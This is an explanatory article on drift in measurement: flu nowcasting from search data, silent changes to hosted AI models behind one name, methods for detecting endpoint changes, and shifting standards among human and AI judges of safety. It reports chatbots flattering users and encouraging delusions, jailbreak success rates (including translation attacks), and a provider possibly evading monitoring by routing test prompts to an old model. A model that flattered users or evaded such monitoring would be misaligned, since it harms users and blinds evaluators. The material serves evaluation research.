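### Search-based nowcasting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still building these models, but both the search data and the official targets have changed. The CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, switched its target from ILI to flu hospital admissions in 2021. Hospitals only had to report these admissions from February 2022, so a model for the new target has a much shorter history to learn from. COVID-19 figures are even more difficult to use. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro et al., 2026) uses American data only up to May 2023, when the public health emergency ended, because case collection and reporting then changed so much that training a model became very difficult.

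Search data have also become worse. Google Correlate, which supplied the search terms for ARGO, closed in 2019. To protect privacy, Google Trends shows a zero when too few people search for a term. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024 and stayed high. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the share of zeros doubled between downloads made in February and April of that year. The researchers suspected another unannounced change to Google's algorithm.

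Djorno and colleagues tested whether such data could still help predict flu admissions. Forecasts using the raw search data were worse than forecasts without it. They then grouped similar terms so that the combined volume would pass Google's privacy threshold, smoothed out the noise using only past data, and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, forecasts were 58% more accurate nationally and 24% more accurate for states than forecasts without search data. They ran this test on past seasons, and removing trends will not correct a sudden change until enough new data arrive to reveal it.

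Mesquita and colleagues tried to choose better search terms at the start. They reasoned that a pandemic produces a great deal of both illness and anxious searching, making the two easier to tell apart. They grouped 42 flu-related terms by how searches for them rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, then used the groups to estimate flu in later seasons. A selected group of terms gave more accurate and more stable estimates than all 42 together. Google's engineers had also used the pandemic to choose new queries in 2009, and their model did well for two winters before it began to drift. Better terms therefore probably reduce the need for recalibration without removing it.

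Researchers have recently applied similar methods elsewhere. *Predicting influenza trends in the context of post-COVID immunity gaps in Macao* (2025) used searches on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, and found that "cold" was the strongest early indicator of flu. However, *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) reports that Brazil's dengue surveillance systems have not widely adopted search data in their predictive models, despite growing evidence that it could help.

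## Does an AI model tested under one name stay the same model?

Google kept its flu formula the same while the searches fed into it changed. The operator of a hosted model, which people use over the internet, can change the model itself without changing its name. The model's answers also depend on the software around it, so a safety score describes the whole system on the date of the test.

### What lies between the name and the answer

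Some model names refer to snapshots, dated versions that the provider says will not change, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A safety score for "deepseek-chat" from the start of that period describes a model that the name no longer refers to.

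Even when the name is a snapshot, the operator can change other parts of the service:

| Layer | What the operator can change | How a safety score could move |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The version behind the name | A different model takes the test |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | One added line can make refusals more or less common |
| Routing | The model or server that handles a request | Sensitive questions may go to a more cautious model |
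| Number precision | The number of bits that store each of the model's weights | Rounding shifts probabilities, so borderline refusals can flip |
| Sampling | The rule for picking each word from the model's probabilities | Rare harmful answers become more or less frequent |
| Reasoning setting | How much the model reasons before it answers | Problems that reasoning corrects may appear or vanish |
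| Filters | Software that blocks requests or answers | The score rises although the model is the same |

A model offered under one name can run with different system prompts and content filters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service filters the content of GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own service lacks that filter. They also found that two companies host the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only one discloses the precision at which it runs.

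The effect of sampling is easy to calculate. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j ÷ T)

Temperature is a setting outside the model that affects how the software picks each token. Suppose that a harmful request leaves only two possible first tokens, and that at a temperature of 1 the one that starts a refusal has a probability of 90% and the one that starts a harmful answer has 10%. The odds of a refusal are then 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making them 81 to 1, so the model refuses 98.8% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likelier token, so the model refuses every time. An evaluator could therefore report a refusal rate of 90%, 98.8% or 100% for the same weights.

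The reasoning setting can hide a change in the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on harmful medical advice. He found that its answers hardly changed when it reasoned first, but with reasoning switched off, they shifted steadily as the amount of harmful training increased.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

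In the best-known early study of such changes, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and reported large differences on several. GPT-4 went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when asked whether a number was prime. Less of its code ran as written, and it answered fewer sensitive questions. Asking the same version again sometimes produced a different answer, but only in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, according to Kaplan's account of the study.

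Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. The study's test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes had used only prime numbers. The March version tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite, so neither was much good at telling them apart. In the coding test, the June version had added formatting marks that stopped its code from running automatically, though the code itself could still be correct.

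In the earlier model of a score, M = a + b × θ, the prime test score barely depended on the ability it was named after (b was close to zero), and a new habit of answering shifted the offset a. A safety evaluator, though, may want to detect such a change in habit. If a chatbot starts complying with requests it used to refuse, users face a new risk even if its abilities are the same. The objection still applies to how people interpret the change, because a chatbot that answers fewer sensitive questions may have become safer or may just be refusing more harmless ones.

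The study is also weaker evidence of silent change than its fame suggests. Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared explicitly different versions. It showed that behaviour can change a great deal in three months, but not that a snapshot had changed while keeping the same name.

### A reversal behind one name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a more striking change, this time under a single model name. They built on SpiralBench, a test of whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user in a 20-turn conversation. A judge marks harmful behaviours in each reply, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

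The original SpiralBench run was in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its conversations through the API in early October. ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but this ratio was roughly reversed in October. ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates. A change in the judge or in Kimi K2 is therefore an unlikely explanation, since either would probably have affected both chatbots.

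The tested name, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias that OpenAI's documentation describes as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI had not promised that the model would stay the same. But someone who relied on the August score could not tell from the name that the score was out of date. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because the comparison used GPT-5 as the judge, and the human graders who also marked the October conversations found helpful behaviour only about 2.6 times as strong as harmful behaviour.

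Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. According to OpenAI, the two API names exist so that researchers can evaluate the models behind the website. The human graders gave these average strengths per turn:

| | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
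| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

Harmful behaviour was 6.5 times as strong in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5 through the API, but 3.3 times as strong on the website. An evaluator who used only the API would have been right that ChatGPT-5 was better but would have overstated the improvement that website users saw. The samples are small, at 14 conversations for each row, and the human graders agreed only moderately. Still, the gap between the two versions of ChatGPT-4o is large, and the website version suggested outside help about 40 times as often as the API version.

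Any of the layers around the model could have caused the gap. For example, OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT may route sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of this routing in the API.

### Faults in serving Claude

An operator can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. None involved a deliberate change to a model.

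The first fault, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had consistently bad experiences while others noticed nothing.

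The other two faults began on 25 August and affected how the software picked each token. The first occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. Its effects varied with unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

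In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) quoted an Anthropic notice that put the disruption to Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours. An evaluator who tested the model during that time could have published a score for a version that existed for less than three days.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting. Anthropic said one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model that normally refuses 90% of them, and every request sent to the wrong server gets a harmful answer. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the expected refusal rate falls to 89.3%, a smaller change than the test's standard error of about one point. If 16% do, it falls to 75.6%, a change large enough to notice easily. But if the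 wrong server turned only one refusal in twenty into a harmful answer, even a 16% share would lower the refusal rate by just 0.7 points. Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Further problems followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in its coding product and related tools:

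| Change | Period | What Anthropic's checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results, but users found the product less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It arose only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and passed code reviews and automated tests |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing showed no decline, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

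A message in the product explained the first change to users. None of the three changes affected the API, so a safety evaluator who tested Claude only through the API would have seen no difference, although people using the coding product were getting worse answers. Users had reported problems in both years, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Anthropic's two accounts deal mainly with quality, and neither reports that Claude became more willing to help with harmful requests. But they show that a company with full access to its own systems can take weeks to find out that their behaviour has changed.

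### From one release to the next

When a provider points an alias to a new release, old scores may no longer apply. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change between releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They tested 12 models, three successive generations from each of four lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, with three wordings of the instructions.

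Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. To estimate how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues pooled each model line's results across its generations and drew random scores from the pooled rates, as if nothing had changed. These simulated scores differed by an average of 2.2 points between generations. Of the 40 observed changes, 19 (47.5%) were downward, so a newer model was almost as likely to score worse as better.

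Qwen's scores show how erratic the changes could be:

| Test | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 50.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| Recognising toxic text (ToxiGen) | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| Refusing only unsafe requests (XSTest) | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |

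All five scores fell from the second generation to the third. The average change differed greatly between lines. Calculated from the published scores, it was 11.3 points for Qwen but only 3.7 for Mistral, which is not far above the estimate for noise.

That estimate is rough. Every model answered the same questions, which reduces random differences, but the three wordings were not independent, which increases them. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and two of those used rule-generated labels. The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, and some generations were larger than the ones before. Leaving out the comparisons where size changed made little difference to the average, which was then 7.7 points.

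The releases were also public and had their own names, so the study doesn't measure how often providers make silent changes. It supports the narrower conclusion that a safety score for one release is a poor guide to the next. Someone who keeps using a score under an alias may be applying it to a new release without knowing that the model has changed.

### Comparing samples of answers

An outsider can't inspect a hosted model's weights but can check whether its answers still follow the same pattern. Comparing one pair of answers is not enough, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the endpoint, the address at which a company serves the model. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights.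 For a closed model, it has to be answers the evaluator saved earlier.

The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

D = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, answers should be as similar between samples as within them, and D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the evaluator can pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times and recalculate D for each split. An original D larger than 95% of the recalculated ones is evidence of a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

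Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had altered by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest reduction in precision.

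They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. Checking one set of prompts cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from the original about as much as a different model would. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

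A mismatch does not show that a model has become less safe or even less accurate. On a set of coding problems, differences in D between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for services that reveal the probabilities behind each token. They send a single letter, "x", and request one token of output along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes different users' requests together. The method therefore averages them over repeated requests:

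S = (1/n) × sum over tokens i of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the lists. As with D, randomly reshuffling the samples shows how large S could be by chance.

The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five open models, some changed by only a single step of extra training. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

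| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in open models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. The researchers used a strict threshold for reporting a change, so their count probably leaves out many smaller ones.

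Only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a way to detect changes from the output alone. The method first looks for prompts where a model's top two or more choices of token are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the weights can then noticeably alter how often each appears. It performed about as well as methods that use token probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that doesn't use them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that the evaluator may have to find new prompts after each change, and instead uses one fixed set for all models.

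Another test needs a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes how Zhu and colleagues draw one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the copy, then rank the endpoint's answer among the copy's answers by probability. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

A provider that wanted to deceive evaluators could defeat some of these tests, for instance by recognising the monitoring prompts and sending them to the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites Cai and colleagues' conclusion that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The tests can also miss honest changes. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a filter for harmful content or a router for sensitive conversations, so an operator could change either without affecting S. To catch such changes, a safety evaluator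 would also need to repeat some harmful and sensitive prompts.

### Matching the endpoint to the published score

Even a perfect test for change would not tell an outsider whether the model now on offer is the one that the provider evaluated before release. Abraham and Bucknall looked for that link at nine companies that serve their own models:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
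| Dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of snapshots that users can select | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match an answer to the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

In its safety report for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not name the dated snapshots it tested. Of the companies in the table, only Anthropic names the snapshot, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The table is based on public documents, so it measures what companies disclose, not how often their models change. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence.

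A stronger link between name and model is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the version is identical to the one tested. For most other services, outsiders must rely on repeated testing, and the terms of service may discourage even that. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have broader rules against competing uses that could cover it.

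## Do the judges of AI answers keep the same standard?

A model's score can change even when the model and the test stay the same, because the people or programs that grade its answers become stricter or more lenient. Some of the best evidence about human judges comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

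Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether complaints about declining chatbots might come from rising standards. They kept only votes comparing two models that should not have changed (dated snapshots and models with openly published weights) and left out aliases. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

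For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast for a verdict that made up 17.1% of all votes. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Visitors' preferences between the two models were much steadier. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model (the one with the better overall record on the site) about two-thirds of the time. From January to August 2024, that share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and then partly recovered.

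### A threshold for acceptance

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

vote "both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r; otherwise prefer the better answer

Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the better answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although they would still prefer the same answer if they had to choose. Closer scrutiny has the same effect as a higher threshold, because a voter who notices more flaws perceives lower quality. Researchers cannot tell from the votes which change occurred, so Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in either case.

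The steady preference for the stronger model rules out some other explanations. If voters had become careless, its share would have drifted towards 50%. If only the stronger model had deteriorated, its share would have fallen. But the share could also have held steady if both models' answers had become worse together, for example because visitors asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the requests, in how companies ran the models, and in the website:

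| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" (points per month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| All, adjusted for the language and content of requests | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Pairs whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| All, measured only between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
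| Pairs with votes spanning at least six months | 1.10 |

The rise appears in every row, but the smallest figure is only about 60% of the main estimate. Some of the rise may therefore have come from something other than the voters, though the rows also cover different pairs and periods. Chen and colleagues checked whether answer length stayed stable in 40 supposedly unchanged models. Only eight passed their strict test, so companies may have changed how they ran some of the others. Answers from the snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview became about 4% shorter each month.

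### Returning voters and newcomers

The average vote could also have become harsher without anyone changing their mind, if enthusiasts used the site first and sceptics arrived later. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared the votes of 24,508 people who had used the site over at least a month with the same people's earlier votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, but this estimate is less precise because there were only 11,642 such votes.

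Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. Experience on the site can't explain this, so people seem to have brought higher standards with them, perhaps from using better models elsewhere. The change was also gradual, and voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote.

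Over the same period, the models on the site improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Anyone watching only that percentage would have concluded that the models had not improved.

### Removing the shared drift

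If voters become harsher towards all models, the votes on other models can show how much to subtract. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 unchanged models with the most votes. For each model, they estimated how harsh voters were each month, using only pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted that estimate from the model's results. In an invented example, if "both are bad" votes rose from 12% to 20% on one model's pairs and by 7 points on all other pairs, only one point of the 8-point rise would remain to be explained by that model.

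Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, and only three models still had a significant rise. This is strong evidence that the drift was common to all the models. The claim that voters caused it depends on the earlier checks, because the correction would also remove the effect of harder questions if they had affected every model equally.

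Those checks have limits. The public data include labels such as language, length and difficulty but not the text of requests or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical requests. They identified voters by scrambled network address, but a whole office may share one address, and one person may appear under several. The average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether better models or something else that grew over the same months raised people's standards. The data end in August 2024, and the voters were volunteers with an interest in comparing AI models.

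### Absolute rates and comparisons

The Arena results suggest that absolute verdicts, such as "acceptable" or "harmful", are more likely to drift than comparisons. A judge who decides whether an answer is acceptable has to compare it with a standard in their head, which can change, while a judge who picks the better of two answers only has to compare them with each other.

Most safety metrics are absolute rates. The refusal rate, the share of toxic answers, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply) all depend on the judge's threshold. If human graders become stricter about what counts as harmful, an unchanged model will appear more dangerous. Developers who train a model on "acceptable" labels from several years may also be mixing standards.

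Chatbot Arena users were not rating answers for harm, so the rise of 1.71 points a month should not be applied to safety tests. On those tests, the change could even go in the other direction. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose over time without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

Safety evaluators can't solve the problem with comparisons alone, because a comparison can show that one model is safer than another but not that either is safe enough to release. If both become more dangerous by the same amount, the comparison may not change. Chen and colleagues suggest asking judges to choose between the answers and to rate separately whether each is acceptable.

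### An updated toxicity scorer

An automated judge's standard can also change, and the operator may not announce it. An early example is the Perspective API, a free online tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Researchers used it to score language models, often copying older scores from published papers instead of running the tool again.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran old texts through the tool again. They first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored by September 2020. In February 2023, the number of openings rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%, which does not match its counts.) Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained such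 large differences.

Some of the changes were clearly improvements. The old version had given a toxicity score of 0.87 out of 1 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new version gave it 0.01. But scores from a better judge still can't be compared with scores from the old one. HELM, a regularly updated comparison of language models, had added models at different times and kept their original toxicity scores. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models. The scores of 13 models changed, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

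The same problem affected research on making models less toxic. The paper introducing the UDDIA method took its rivals' results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods with one version of the tool, UDDIA's worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to its rivals than in the published comparison.

### Replacing or rewording an AI judge

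In a pilot study reported in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of AI judge matters by giving two judges the same 2,376 saved answers that Google's Gemini had given to harmful requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 6.4% of the answers as unsafe, while Qwen 3.8 Flash marked 17.4%. Qwen flagged nearly all the answers that Claude did, plus 266 more, as if it had a lower threshold for harm. The judges agreed much more often on whether Gemini had refused, giving the same verdict for 97.9% of answers.

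The gap was smaller in the main experiment, where the judges flagged about 6.9% and 8.5% of Gemini's answers. An evaluator therefore can't measure the difference between two judges once and assume it applies to every later set of answers.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark them under 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. The three versions below also asked for the same step-by-step procedure and differed only in phrasing, including how they described the judge:

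| Description of the judge | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "senior AI safety evaluator" | 15.3% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| "expert in AI safety assessment" | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| "seasoned content safety specialist" | 33.3% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 5.2% |

The figures show the share of each model's answers that the judge marked as harmful. With the first description, Kimi and GPT-4.1 look equally safe, but with the third, Kimi looks more than twice as harmful as GPT-4.1. Across all 12 versions, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

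The rankings of the six models were more stable than the rates. Zhang found an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. DeepSeek nearly always ranked as the least safe, and most of the reversals were between models with similar scores. Changing the wording moved the rate for copyright requests by 39.6 points but moved no other category by more than 5.4, so wording may matter most where people would also disagree about what is harmful. Zhang had no human verdicts to show which version of the instructions was most accurate.

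Judges can also fail in ways that look like a change in the model under test. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals in biology research, describes a judge that labelled 58.1% of answers "non-responsive", which the main test counted as a refusal. Two other judges gave this label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. When the researchers read the affected answers, they found long technical replies that the judge had mislabelled. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined to mark a quarter of the items in one task, while another marked them all, and that rewording the instructions can change whether a judge answers. Dropping the unmarked items can bias a safety score, because judges probably decline the most sensitive items most often.

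In tests for social bias, a judge may miss unequal treatment. If a model refuses requests about one nationality more often than another, a judge that sees one answer at a time cannot detect the pattern. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) gave the same refusals to four judges. The share flagged as biased ranged from 1.6% for a Mistral model to 98.4% for a small Gemma model, which also flagged most other answers.

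### New versions of the same judge

Two studies found that updating a judge to a newer version caused large and unpredictable shifts in its judgments, though both concern the quality of writing or research, not safety. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and compared five older versions with their successors. Every update changed how strict the marking was, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two years could have seen marks fall sharply with no change in its students' writing.

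Correlation with human marks, the usual check on an automated marker, would have given little warning of how much the judges differed in strictness. All 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points. Google Flu Trends likewise had high correlations in years when its estimates were far too high.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three open models the same research proposals to score. They measured the change in the average score in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the scores vary. They also checked how many of the top 30% of proposals changed, and how much of that went beyond the change expected when one version marks everything twice:

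| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% replaced | Beyond repeat marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on a similar set of proposals, so newer versions are not consistently harsher or kinder.

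The averages hide two more serious problems. The new version of Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average hardly moved. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a different, specific justification for each. In the earlier formula for a score, M = a + b × θ, an evaluator can correct for a change in the judge's offset a alone. If the sensitivity b falls to almost zero, as with Mistral, the scores barely depend on θ, and correcting them can't recover it. If the judge now scores proposals on different qualities, as Gemma seems to, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new order. The Gemma result also shows that comparisons offer much less protection when the judge changes between tests.

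### When a biased but constant judge is good enough

One reply is that an inaccurate judge can still track change if its errors stay the same. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is losing weight. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for attack success rates that shows when this works. It is the same as the earlier one for refusal rates, M = f + (s − f) × θ, except that s and f are now the shares of successful and failed attacks that the judge marks as successful. If s and f stay the same between two tests, the reported change is (s − f) times the true change. With s at 90% and f at 10%, for instance, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 8, which is slightly too small but in the right direction.

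Pilot results from Zhou and colleagues similarly support comparisons made with a single judge. They measured how much more often Gemini gave unsafe help when the harmful part of a request was in another language. The difference was 11.5 points with Claude as the judge and 9.9 with Qwen, even though Qwen rated answers unsafe almost three times as often overall.

However, s and f can change even if nobody touches the judge, because they also depend on the answers it has to mark. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates differ by 14 points. The values of s and f below follow from their figures:

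| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (θ) | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge recognises (s) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that it marks as successful (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate (M) | 46% | 60% |

If A and B were old and new releases of one model, an evaluator would conclude that the new release was less safe, possibly only because its style of answering had changed. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

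Even a fixed word list can fail in this way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of scoring eight kinds of attack on three models. The simplest counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. It gave an average success rate of 68.3%, compared with 20.0% for a trained classifier and 26.8% for an AI judge. The procedures also differed in how they chose among several answers, so the scoring method is not the only cause of the gap. The gap was widest for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, where the word list gave 96.0% and the AI judge 2.7%. Many of the answers from one model only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An evaluator who used the same word list every year would see success rates jump if this kind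 of attack became popular.

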